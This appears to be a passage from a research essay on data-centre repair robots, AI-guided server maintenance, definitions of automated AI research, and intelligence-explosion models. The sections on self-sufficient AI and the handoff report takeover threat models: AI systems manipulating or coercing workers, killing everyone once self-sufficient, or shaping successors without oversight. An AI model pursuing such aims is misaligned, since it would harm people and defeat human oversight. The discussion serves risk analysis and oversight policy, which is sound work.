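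Meta's simpler robots are further along. Some move heavy racks and others track inventory, and both kinds now work at several sites. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables. Their greyscale cameras also can't tell a green status light from a red one, which is a problem because Meta also uses the inventory robots to inspect failures, according to Novara Media. A colour camera would presumably fix that, but every robot in these trials has trouble with cables.

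The Meta worker's estimate that robots could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles depends on a working cable-swapping system, which Meta does not yet have. The estimate is compatible with Meta's need for more skilled workers, since the company is training people for other trades.

Meta has not published success rates. Helen Oleynikova, who runs another robotics company, told WIRED there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution".

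### Why reseating a plug is hard

Microsoft's researchers have published much more about how their robots work. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes what technicians do when a network link fails. They first reseat the optical module. If the link fails again, they clean the module and the end of the optical fibre, because a speck of dirt can block the light. After that they replace the module and the cable, and finally the network card or the switch.

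Microsoft built robots for the first two steps. One grips and moves optical modules. The other detaches the fibre from the module, inspects both, cleans them and puts them back together. It can inspect an eight-fibre cable in under 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. The researchers were not working on replacing fibres, which usually means laying a new cable in the trunks beside and above the racks.

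Hong and colleagues adapt the car industry's levels of driving automation to data centres. The last column shows roughly where the robots described above fall on this scale.

| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Technicians do everything by hand | Most repairs today |
| 1 | Technicians operate automated devices | Microsoft's cleaning robot, used on its own |
| 2 | Robots do particular tasks under supervision or by remote control | Meta's Watney robots |
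| 3 | Robots do whole tasks with little supervision | Possibly Meta's rack movers |
| 4 | Robots do every repair with no supervision | None |

In 2024 the researchers thought that running an entire data centre at Level 4 was many years away. They also expected the later levels to be easier once robots had reached Level 2. That is doubtful, because the last few per cent of cases are often the hardest to automate.

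Crowding is the main difficulty. A single switch holds up to 96 optical modules, and a rack can hold many switches, so hundreds of thin, fragile cables hang in front of the sockets. The robot often has to move other cables before its gripper can fit beside a module, and cables bend in ways that are hard to predict. The modules also vary. Microsoft's data centres use tens of designs, which differ in the colour, shape and stiffness of the end that a person or robot grips.

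### How a robot reaches the module

In *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments*, Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues explain how one Microsoft robot handles optical transceivers. Two cameras photograph the transceiver's pull tab, the strip a technician tugs to release it, and software locates five points on the tab in three dimensions. The software then builds a 3D model of the nearby cables.

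Most planning software for robots treats every object as an obstacle to avoid. Here that would leave no route to the module, so the planner lets the gripper push cables aside in some directions but not others. The gripper may push a cable down, for example, but not up, because a cable above it could get caught when it closes. The planner then searches for the shortest permitted path. The gripper has to stop within a millimetre of its target, with only the correct cable above it.

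In 1,000 simulated scenes, the gripper got into position 92.6% of the time. In 30 trials with real cables, the robot reseated the module 25 times (83.3%). The two rates aren't directly comparable because the simulation gave the planner the exact position of every cable and ended before the robot gripped anything, while the real robot had to find the cables with its cameras and reseat the module. With only 30 trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%.

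Most of the failures were at the edges of the switch, where the cables come together in a bundle. All the trials used a single row of cables, which the researchers call moderate clutter. They say denser arrangements will need other ways of parting the cables.

The group has since tried using two robot arms, as Khurana, Hogg and colleagues describe in *Chopstick-Inspired Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Datacenter Automation*. One arm slides a chopstick-like tool between the cables and opens a gap in front of the socket without gripping any of them. The second arm then inserts the optical module through the gap. According to *CRAFT*, Microsoft's web page about the team's work, the first arm needs no force sensor and no separate plan for each cable.

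The same page describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch from a GB200 rack. This robot does sense force, because it has to feel for the socket and line up the connector. Microsoft reports a "high success rate" but gives no number for this robot or for the two-armed work.

### A robot that cleans connectors

In a more detailed test published by the chip company Analog Devices, researchers trained a robot arm to unplug a fibre connector, wipe it on a cleaning pad and plug it back in (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*). A person guided the arm through each stage about 100 times, and a neural network learned to imitate those movements. The researchers tested six combinations of cameras and other sensors 48 times each.

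The best combination scored 76%, and the simplest, with one camera on the robot's wrist, scored 36%. The score averages the success rates for gripping the connector and plugging it back in, so it is higher than the share of trials in which the robot finished the job. A score of 76% means about 73 successes out of a possible 96, two for each of 48 trials. The combinations with better vision gripped the connector in 42 to 47 trials (88% to 98%), which leaves 26 to 31 successful insertions for the best combination. It therefore finished the job in 54% to 65% of trials.

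The test was also easier than real work because every neighbouring socket was empty. The researchers chose this partly because their two-fingered gripper isn't dexterous enough to work among tightly packed connectors. Even so, the robot failed when someone removed a red block that had been in the background during training, and when the cable along its arm was loose instead of tied down. The researchers got around the first problem by cropping the images and the second by holding the cable in place with pulleys.

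Following one cable through a tangle is also still a research problem. *TRACE* (2026), a study of robots that trace cables of a single colour, reports that performance drops when the background is cluttered.

### What a robot would have to achieve

A robot can be slower than a technician and still be worth having, because broken servers spend most of their time waiting. Hong and colleagues report that physical repairs usually take days, and they hope robots will cut this to minutes. Under the assumptions used earlier for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, repair labour costs about $1.6 million a year, while the computing lost as servers wait for repair is worth about $17 million. A robot always beside the racks could recover some of that $17 million, but it could not shorten the hours of testing.

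Robots that only walk and look are already on sale. Fortune (2026) reports that Spot, a four-legged robot that data centres can use for security patrols, costs $175,000 to $300,000, and that its maker estimates it pays for itself within two years. Robots that can also handle cables will probably cost more, but the operator of a large cluster could afford several.

For repair robots, avoiding accidents matters more than speed. Technicians who push cables aside to reach a part sometimes disturb other links, causing what Hong and colleagues call cascading failures. If a robot knocks out a link and a whole 100,000-GPU cluster takes ten minutes to restart, the lost time costs about $33,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, as much as leaving one server idle for 87 days. If the robot saves five days of waiting on each repair, worth $1,920, it loses money if it stops the run more than once in every 17 repairs.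 The published trials are too small to show whether robots can meet that standard. Training in separate groups of GPUs would reduce the cost of each accident.

Robots that can do most repairs might eliminate most of the technicians' jobs, but not all. If they took over 80% of the estimated 45 hours of daily repair work, nine hours would be left, or roughly one shift. An operator could cover that with about two full-time technicians instead of ten if it let servers that failed overnight wait until morning. Eliminating the last two jobs would be much harder, because the remaining repairs would be the ones robots can't do, and someone would also have to repair the robots.

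Hong and colleagues suggest redesigning hardware so that there are fewer kinds of parts and robots can grip them more easily. They also argue against humanoid robots for most data-centre tasks, because technicians' fingers are often too big for the gaps between modules. They prefer many small machines with special grippers.

### AI that directs human hands

Until robots are good enough to do the repairs, AI can choose each step and a technician can carry it out. Google's repair system already works this way, and Wen and colleagues report that it has run for six months on more than 50 clusters.

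The system also adapts quickly to new machines, because much of what it learned from NVIDIA's H100 servers carries over to the newer H200. When the H200 became generally available, the model got 72% of repair cases right, compared with 60% for Google's hand-written rules. Four months later it got 94% right.

Using software to direct technicians has its own risks. One version of Google's system estimates how likely each possible repair is to work, but it can greatly overestimate the odds for repairs that technicians have rarely tried. It therefore ignores any repair that is too unusual for the situation. Wen and colleagues warn that a strange instruction could waste work, make technicians trust the system less or even damage the hardware, for example if someone swapped a high-voltage part with the power on. The records of past repairs also contain mistakes, so they don't always show what the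 technician did.

A camera on the technician could help with that. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a June 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra asked about a future in which unskilled workers wear head-mounted cameras and an AI system tells them what to do through earpieces. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thought this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people can do at a reasonable cost. They were discussing a whole society working this way, and Lee doubted that people would put up with it.

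The idea is much more plausible for a data centre. A person who can follow instructions and push a plug into a socket could probably do a lot of the cable work. But Wen and colleagues did not test their system with untrained people, and some jobs, such as replacing a liquid-cooled tray, require manual skill as well as the right diagnosis.

### Self-sufficient AI

The debate in *Asterisk* was about a much more distant milestone, self-sufficient AI, which Cotra had defined in early 2026. AI systems would reach it once they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely, even if every human suddenly died. They would need chips, power stations, factories and mines, and robots to build and maintain them all. Repair would be the first requirement, because without it the systems would eventually shut down.

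This definition of self-sufficient AI depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power stations but people still ran them all, AI would not be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for to close quickly, because companies that make chips and AI would be racing to automate their own work.

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

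### Brains or hands

Much of the disagreement is about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra believes the main obstacle is their software, as it was for self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, so there would be robots to run better software, and production is growing. Cotra expects training on a wide range of physical tasks to produce general skills, much as training on a wide range of text did.

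Lee thinks robots' bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, which is difficult for robots. Lee's other objection is that robots aren't durable. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether a steady doubling in production would solve these problems. Lee agreed that costs fall predictably as production grows, but said this doesn't help if an elbow motor wears out every week.

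Lee's evidence comes from simpler machines. Six years earlier, Lee had seen Starship's small delivery robots carrying lunches around a university campus, and they seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations about ten years ago, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very hard.

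The data-centre trials offer some support for both Cotra's view and Lee's. In the Analog Devices test, better sensing and software raised the score from 36% to 76% with the same arm and gripper, which fits Cotra's view. But that gripper was too clumsy to work between neighbouring connectors, and Sarantopoulos and colleagues concluded that their own gripper needed a redesign, as Lee's view would suggest.

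But neither result shows that a robot needs a human-like hand. Microsoft used a chopstick to deal with crowded cables, and Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if engineers redesigned the machines around them, for example with bigger knobs. Lee expects specialised robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, with a person doing the rest. If that holds for training clusters, they could need very few technicians quite soon, even though Lee expects full self-sufficiency to be far off.

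Lee and Cotra also disagree about know-how. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the know-how has never been written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this know-how because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Google's repair system is a small example of such training, since it learned partly from records of what technicians had tried. But it also needed experts to label faults, which takes many months for each new type of machine.

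Cotra also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoid robots, if systems far more intelligent than people designed tiny machines that copy themselves as living cells do. Lee does not rule this out but thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

### How many people would still be needed

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track that number as it falls. She thinks it plausible that millions of robots and only thousands of people could one day sustain a large AI population.

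Lee thinks the number would be far higher, saying tens of millions at one point in the debate and later that it might be millions or even hundreds of millions. Lee argues that robots might do 99% of a job, but someone has to be there for the last 1%, and the jobs are spread around the world. If a factory needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Lee also mentions logging, climbing telephone poles and connecting fibres in crawl spaces.

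Server repair is at most 0.1% of this total of tens of millions. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of a million GPUs needs about 200 people to repair its servers, so 50 such clusters would need about 10,000. A company could therefore automate all its server repairs and be hardly any closer to self-sufficient AI.

### Why Cotra links the milestone to extinction

Cotra studies the risk of AI takeover, and chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because it bears on the worst version of that risk, in which AI systems kill everyone. If they did this before they could maintain their own hardware, they would soon stop working too. AI systems with the goal of surviving would therefore have to become self-sufficient first.

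If AI systems lost all human help, power failure would become a problem before broken GPUs did. Most of a cluster's servers would probably last a year without repairs, but its electricity would probably fail long before that, because power stations need fuel and staff.

Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control and keep it before they are self-sufficient, while still relying on people for important physical work. They might manipulate or force some people into building what they need. The number of workers AI needs therefore matters even before it reaches zero. If AI needed a million workers, it would have to control or persuade a large population, but if it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers might be enough. For this reason, Cotra says developers should put safeguards in place before AI becomes self-sufficient.

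## Does cluster repair count as AI research and development?

Self-sufficient AI would, by definition, have to repair its own servers. Automated AI research is a narrower milestone, and the people who define it disagree about whether it includes work on the cluster, which affects the dates they forecast. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that leading AI companies expect AI agents to take over all of AI R&D between 2027 and 2028. Robots may still have trouble with dense cabling then, so the forecast is much easier to believe if AI R&D doesn't include plugging in cables.

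### Forecasters' definitions

Forethought describes its imagined systems as able to replace any remote R&D worker, and also as automating every task in AI R&D. The two descriptions match only if all AI R&D is remote work. If swapping a GPU counts as R&D, the systems could replace every remote worker and still leave some R&D to people.

Forethought probably did not have repair in mind. It attributes AI progress to more computing power and better software, where "software" means basically everything except the raw hardware. More computing power comes from spending more money or designing better chips. A technician who reseats a cable does none of these things and only restores computing power the company already had.

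Cotra's test in Planned Obsolescence is based on people's jobs. She would call AI R&D fully automated if the leading AI company fired all its members of technical staff and its technical progress on relevant benchmarks slowed by less than 25%, a threshold she admits is arbitrary.

AI companies give the title "member of technical staff" to their researchers and engineers, so the test would normally leave data-centre technicians in their jobs. Many technicians also work for other companies. If Upstage, which trained its model on the Korean cluster described earlier, had fired all its technical staff, the other four organisations involved could have kept running the machines.

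The test can therefore give different answers for two companies with identical AI systems and clusters. If one employs its own technicians and gives them the title while the other rents its servers, only the first would lose its repairs. The difference would be small at first, because an unrepaired cluster would probably take six to fourteen months to lose a quarter of its servers.

Cotra also has a more general scheme for any sector of the economy. In every major sector so far, removing all the people would cut output by 100%, because the machines would sit idle. A sector reaches "adequacy" when that loss first falls below 100%. At "parity", removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output.

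The loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% without modern machinery, but they would fall by 100% without people, so farming has not reached adequacy.

She applies the three milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which could include cluster repair. She thinks AI research could reach adequacy within a couple of years, if it hasn't already, then parity in another couple of years and supremacy within a year after that. Production would follow as AI systems learned physical skills and companies built enough robots. For a while, then, people would still do physical repairs such as changing cables, even though their involvement in AI research would be a hindrance.

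Cotra sets no time limit for adequacy, which makes it awkward to apply to a cluster. If every technician left today, a training run would continue almost unaffected for weeks, but after ten years little working hardware would remain. Large clusters can therefore already manage without technicians for a week, but are nowhere near able to do so for ten years.

### Lists of research tasks

Another approach is to list everything AI researchers do and see how much of it AI can do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is named after O\*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks. O\*NET's entry for computer scientists is too vague for tracking automation, so three Epoch researchers listed more than 60 tasks at frontier AI companies and sorted them into six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

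Epoch AI lists "hardware infrastructure operations" as one of three headings in its running category, beside monitoring runs and keeping finished models available to users. This work keeps large clusters "healthy, well-utilized, and quickly recoverable". Epoch AI therefore counts as AI R&D some work that Cotra could classify as production.

That description would fit both an engineer who writes scheduling software and a technician who replaces GPUs, but the way Epoch AI built the list suggests that the task is the engineer's. The researchers set out to break down an AI researcher's job, and they split any task whose parts AI would plausibly automate at very different times. Removing a server from a run and replacing its GPU clearly fit that rule, since software already removes servers but robots can't yet be relied on to replace GPUs. A single task that covered both would go against the researchers'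 method.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI "adds nothing", to 5, where AI does it end to end with little or no human involvement. The scale measures AI's contribution rather than automation in general. Ordinary programs already decide which servers to remove from a run, and people now rarely make that decision by hand. Read literally, the scale could still rate it 0.

The same difficulty arises in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open model for mathematics and search. Nine core contributors each rated how far AI had taken over 11 kinds of work, on a five-level scale. The paper notes that conventional automation can also produce the behaviour it describes at level two, so raters should look at what the AI agent itself does. Its list of work includes "resource platform management", which it groups with the design of training software under infrastructure engineering. The paper therefore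 also counts cluster work as AI research and development, but apparently as a software job.

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list to sort the text and code that its coding agents produced for its researchers between January and August 2026, again grouping hardware under "running". This method cannot detect hands-on repair, even if the list includes it, because a person swapping a GPU doesn't generate any text. However, OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who build infrastructure, manage projects or provide other support.

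OpenAI also reports that its agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This is cluster work, and AI is taking over some of it, but all of it is done on a computer.

Shorter descriptions of AI research tend to leave hardware out or mention it only in passing. Eight researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed in 2024 described their work as a loop of hypotheses, experiments and results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a frontier model into research and engineering, and its examples of engineering include "standing up the infrastructure". Setting up a cluster can involve a lot of physical work, though Anthropic probably means the software side. Toner and colleagues leave hardware management out of the core functions of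 AI R&D.

### Who is in charge

Pistillo and colleagues, at the safety organisation Apollo Research, focus more on who has control than on a list of tasks. They call the gradual transfer of AI R&D to AI agents the "handoff". It is complete once agents develop their own successors without any human direction, execution, review or authorisation.

Execution is the part that might include repair. The examples given are writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the feedback that models learn from. Authorisation means approving decisions that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as starting an expensive training run or releasing a model. Taking one faulty server out of a run is far too minor a decision to count.

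Leaving technicians out makes sense because Pistillo and colleagues worry that a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) could shape its successors while nobody is checking. A technician who replaces a network card learns nothing about what the model in training will do. The technician has physical access to the machines and could cut the power, which may matter in an emergency, but somebody else would have to know there was a reason to.

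At its extreme, this reasoning would count an AI company as fully automated even if hundreds of people worked on the data-centre floor, as long as AI systems made all the decisions. Google's repair system already works a little like this, since it selects which part technicians should try next.

### Two official rules

Governments faced the same question long before training clusters existed, because they had to decide whose work to count in research statistics and whose wages to subsidise.

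R&D statistics usually follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual*. Its 2015 edition counts an activity as R&D if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. Replacing a dead GPU with an identical one is systematic, but it is not novel or creative. The manual also generally excludes troubleshooting, unless the fault shows that more research is needed.

The OECD's definition of R&D staff is wider than its definition of R&D. It includes technicians who do technical tasks for researchers or use research equipment under their supervision, and others who provide a direct service to a research project. It excludes indirect support staff, such as maintenance, security and canteen workers, although their pay counts towards total R&D spending as an overhead. A data-centre technician who works through a queue of repair tickets looks more like maintenance staff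 than a research technician, despite the job title. A technician who builds and adjusts test racks for a team studying new hardware would probably count as R&D staff.

The US research tax credit, which lets companies take part of their research costs off their tax bill, covers more kinds of work. It applies to the wages of people who do research, directly supervise it or give it "direct support". Under the Treasury's regulations, direct support includes cleaning laboratory equipment used in the research and machining a part for an experimental model. A janitor who does general cleaning in the same laboratory doesn't qualify, and neither do the staff who prepare the scientists' pay.

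By analogy, a technician who repairs servers in a research-only cluster has a fairly good claim to be counted, since repairing the equipment is at least as close to the research as cleaning it. If the cluster also serves paying customers, only the hours spent supporting research would count. A company that rents its cluster has no technicians' wages to claim, but it can include some of the rent for computers used in research, which presumably covers the supplier's repair costs.

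### The same five tasks under each definition

Five jobs on a training cluster are enough to compare these definitions. An engineer might design a recovery protocol, like Meta's method of dropping a failed group of GPUs and letting it rejoin. Someone might trace silent data corruption to the server causing it, or decide to remove a server from a run. A technician might swap a GPU, and a plumber might fix a leak in the building's coolant pipes.

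| Task | Forethought | Cotra | Epoch AI | OECD rule on R&D staff | US tax credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a recovery protocol | Yes | Research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tracing silent data corruption | Yes | Research | Yes | Yes, if done for a research project | Yes, if done for a research project |
| Deciding to remove a server | Yes | Research or production | Yes | Yes, if done for a research project | Yes, if done for a research project |
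| Swapping a GPU | No | Production | Unclear | Usually not | Probably, on a research cluster |
| Fixing a coolant leak in the building | No | Production | Almost certainly not | No | No |

The top and bottom rows are uncontroversial. Developing a new recovery protocol is research, and Meta's engineers published theirs as a paper. Plumbing is not AI research. A leak inside a server tray would be harder to classify, because fixing it means working on the research machine itself, as swapping a GPU does.

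The definitions agree less about tracing silent data corruption than they appear to in the table. The work is skilled and protects the experiment, but the OECD would normally class it as troubleshooting, so the person doing it might count as R&D staff even though the activity would not count as R&D. The classification would change if that person found a new kind of fault or a new way to detect a known one.

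All the definitions count the decision to remove a server as remote work close to the research, at least when the server belongs to a research run. The decision is hard to measure, though, because software already makes it, so firing the technical staff would hardly affect it in Cotra's test. Her idea of AI production also includes running AI systems and, taken literally, would cover even the recovery protocol, so asking who does a job is more useful than asking what the job is for.

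The main disagreement is over GPU repair. Forethought excludes it because a person has to be in the building, and Cotra excludes it because it is part of running machines. Under the OECD's rule it is usually maintenance, but the tax credit's example of the laboratory worker suggests that it counts as research. Forethought's distinction depends on where the work happens, while the two official rules depend on whom the work serves. The official rules could therefore count a technician on a research cluster and exclude a remote engineer who keeps a chatbot online for customers.

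### If research stops without repair

The simplest reason to count repair as AI research is that the research would eventually stop without it. Cotra uses a similar test, asking how much progress would slow if a group of people disappeared. By that test, technicians are essential if their absence lasts several years.

Being essential to AI research is too broad a test for counting as part of it, because many other people are essential too. A cluster stops at once without electricity but keeps running for months without technicians, so by this test power station staff would have a stronger claim to be AI researchers than the technicians. Chip-factory workers would come next, and the people who mine the raw materials would also have some claim.

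A supporter of including repair could reply that technicians at a training cluster work only for AI, while a power station serves a whole region. But some factory workers also make only AI chips, so the list would still grow. Another reply is that technicians work directly on the research equipment. This gives a clear boundary, close to the one in the tax credit, but it drops the original argument from necessity, since work on the equipment is no more necessary than electricity.

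So the argument from necessity supports putting repair in Cotra's category of AI production, which also includes power plants and chip factories. It doesn't justify counting repair alone as research.

### If repair takes expertise

Researchers have sometimes had to deal with broken machines themselves. When the AI company Imbue set up a cluster to train a 70-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the machines failed to boot. Most of the causes were physical, such as Ethernet cables unplugged or in the wrong socket, broken power supplies and bad drives. Imbue's engineers also struggled to trace problems to the component responsible. At a company this small, the same people may well set up the servers and run the experiments on them.

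This is a good reason to count diagnosis as part of AI research, as most of the definitions do, but a weaker reason to count repair. Moving a cable takes very little knowledge once an engineer knows it is in the wrong socket. Google's repair system already separates diagnosis from repair.

Cotra and Lee debated whether people without expertise could follow an AI system's directions. If such people could, the argument from expertise would get weaker as AI improved. It would be weakest once AI could do every remote job, which is the point that forecasters of software-only automation care about.

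Some repairs would still take manual skill, but that alone doesn't make them research. AI companies also depend on expert lawyers and electricians, and people don't count their work when asking how much of AI research is automated.

### Physical work in other sciences

In many sciences, handling equipment is part of doing research. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most R&D jobs take much more than abstract reasoning, so AI could not take them over by reasoning well alone. A chemist who mixes the wrong quantities gets the wrong result, so the mixing is part of the experiment. On this view, defining AI research as remote work counts only the part that is easiest for AI.

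The comparison works less well for a training cluster. Mixing chemicals is a step in the experiment, and changing it changes the result. A technician who swaps a faulty GPU fits an equivalent part so that the run can use the server again as if the fault had never happened. This is more like mending the laboratory's freezer. A failed freezer can ruin an experiment and a faulty GPU can corrupt a model, but both repairs restore the conditions that the researchers had assumed.

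Repair work can be part of at least one kind of AI research. When a team tests a new type of rack, fitting parts, moving cables and seeing what breaks are steps in its experiment. Forethought would treat such work as hardware R&D, which its software-only scenario excludes.

### If repair produces no new knowledge

The most direct reason not to count repair as AI R&D is that nobody learns anything from it. It only leaves the company with a working GPU, as it had before the fault. The OECD requires R&D to be novel, which would exclude repair for the same reason.

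This argument would exclude too much if applied strictly. A researcher who watches a training run for ten hours and sees nothing unusual has discovered nothing, yet Epoch AI lists monitoring runs as a research task, and hardly anyone would object. Much of the other work on its list is also routine. These tasks count as research because of the project they serve, and the OECD treats research staff the same way. A technician who repairs a server for a research run also serves the project, though less directly.

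Repair can also produce knowledge, since Google's diagnostic model learned partly from technicians' records. However, the learning happened when software analysed those records, and the software could do that from anywhere. Keeping good records is probably the part of a technician's work closest to research.

Novelty can't be the reason to exclude repair from AI R&D if monitoring runs is included. A better reason is that an AI agent that can write training code can probably learn to monitor a run with the same tools, but it would need a robot to swap a GPU. Progress on that robot depends on grippers, cameras and the design of the racks. Epoch AI's method of splitting tasks by when AI could automate them supports the same distinction. On that basis, designing recovery systems, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do with a server belong to AI R&D, and physical repair belongs to AI production.

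### What the choice changes

Counting repair as AI research and development would barely affect most measures of automation. Suppose an AI company has 1,000 people in its research organisation and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. By the earlier estimate, server repairs would take 10 to 33 technicians, so including them would make the organisation 1% to 3% larger. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. An extra 3% of human labour would lower that to about 5.5.

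The same is true of a list of tasks. If swapping parts were one of 60 tasks on Epoch AI's scale, and AI did the other 59 without help, the average rating would be 4.9 out of 5, even though technicians still swapped the parts. But a claim that AI had automated every task would be false until robots could swap parts too.

Whether repair counts affects a proposal that Pistillo and colleagues make to the US government. They want AI companies to report how far AI has automated each kind of research task, with a warning flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task. If the official list of research tasks included hands-on repair, one person replacing network cards could keep the flag from going up, even if AI chose the research questions, ran the experiments and trained the next model. A government that used the flag to watch for a loss of human oversight would need to leave physical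 repair off the list or have it reported separately.

Someone worried about what AI systems could do without any people would want to count cluster repair. AI has not reached the milestone that Cotra proposes in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) if there is even one essential job that only people can do.

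## Does the need for repair limit how fast software-only automation could go?

Forecasts of software-only automation often claim both that AI research will need no people and that AI progress would speed up even on a fixed stock of hardware. The need for repair means the first claim could not hold for long, at least until robots can do the repairs, because a cluster without technicians would probably lose more than half its servers within three years.

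The claim about speed could still be true, because AI systems might do all the research at a company while a few dozen technicians change the cables. Repair would slow such a company only if it took more and more of the technicians' time as research sped up, or if too few technicians were available.

### The feedback argument

The feedback argument is that better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, whose extra research may more than offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought compares the two effects using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

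In Forethought's toy calculation, each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last, so r is about 1.7. Forethought estimates from past progress in AI that r is between 1 and 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed stock of hardware, since researchers may have found many past improvements only because they had more computing power for experiments every year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already handle, and capability is the share of research tasks it can handle at all. Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and progress accelerates only if both exceed 1. The inputs are very uncertain, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli cautions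 that this is not the probability of an explosion.

The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen call the same possibility a "software-only singularity", and Greenblatt estimates a roughly 50% chance that it is feasible. None of these estimates includes repair.

### A model with repair

Repair is easy to add. Let A be the efficiency of the software, starting at 1, and let K be the share of the cluster's servers that work. The number of AI researchers the cluster can run is proportional to A × K. If research speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, and ideas get harder to find at the rate given by r, then

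growth rate of A = g × K × A^(1 − 1/r)

where g is the growth rate at the start with every server working. Broken servers slow progress through K. If parallel researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, as Tadepalli assumes they may, losing some of them would cost a little less than this formula implies.

The number of technicians it takes to keep K near 1 is

T = fN/m

where N is the number of servers, f is how many repairs each server needs a month and m is how many repairs a technician can do in a month. A does not appear in this formula. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs 10 to 33 technicians for server repairs. Forethought estimates that the computing power used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. If the software became a thousand times more efficient, the same computing power could run hundreds of millions,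 and the cluster would still need 10 to 33 technicians.

The failure rate depends on the number of parts and how long each lasts. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that GPUs use to communicate, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average. Five years is 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links a failure would occur about every 26 minutes. Better AI software would not change this calculation, and a cluster with more links would fail more often.

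Repair is therefore a fixed burden, and it becomes less important as research speeds up. In the toy calculation, the first doubling takes two months, during which a cluster that loses 2% of its servers a month would lose about 4%. The tenth doubling takes less than five days, during which the cluster would lose about 0.3%.

### If nobody does the repairs

The same model shows what would happen without technicians. An unrepaired cluster does less than a month's worth of work each month, so progress falls behind the schedule for a fully working cluster. If the cluster loses servers at a continuous rate c, the work it has done by time t, measured in months of a full cluster's output, is

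(1 − e^(−ct)) / c

If a cluster is never repaired and loses a fraction c of its remaining servers each month, its total output never exceeds 1/c months of full output, however long it runs. That is about 50 months if it loses 2% a month, and about 20 months if it loses 5%.

Forethought's toy explosion requires eight months of full output. The next table shows how long it and slower explosions that require more output would take without repair.

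| Time needed with every server working | 2% lost a month | 5% lost a month |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 8.7 months | 10.3 months |
| 18 months | 22 months | 50 months |
| 36 months | 64 months | Never |
| 60 months | Never | Never |

A lack of repairs would hardly affect a fast explosion but might prevent a slow one. The table again leaves out failures of shared equipment. Its times mark the point where the formula gives infinite progress, but physical limits would slow progress before then.

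Repair matters little over a year, even if progress is slowing down. Forethought gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, so five doublings take about 300 days. Those five doublings would take about five weeks longer on a cluster losing 2% of its servers a month.

### The weak-link argument

Some economists think a few slow tasks could limit the gains from AI, however fast AI does the rest. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if output on some tasks is unlimited.

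Suppose that a group of tasks accounts for a share s of all costs, and machines become infinitely good at them. Jones and Tonetti show that output then rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

If AI did all the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of US output, and did it infinitely well, total output would rise by less than a fifth at the preferred value of σ = 0.3, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and other work. At σ = 0.5, it would rise by half.

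They also consider a longer-run case in which machines can never do 5% of tasks. In that case, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. They expect people to keep some jobs for at least several decades, including rewiring the electrical system in a renovated building, which is similar to some of the work in a data centre.

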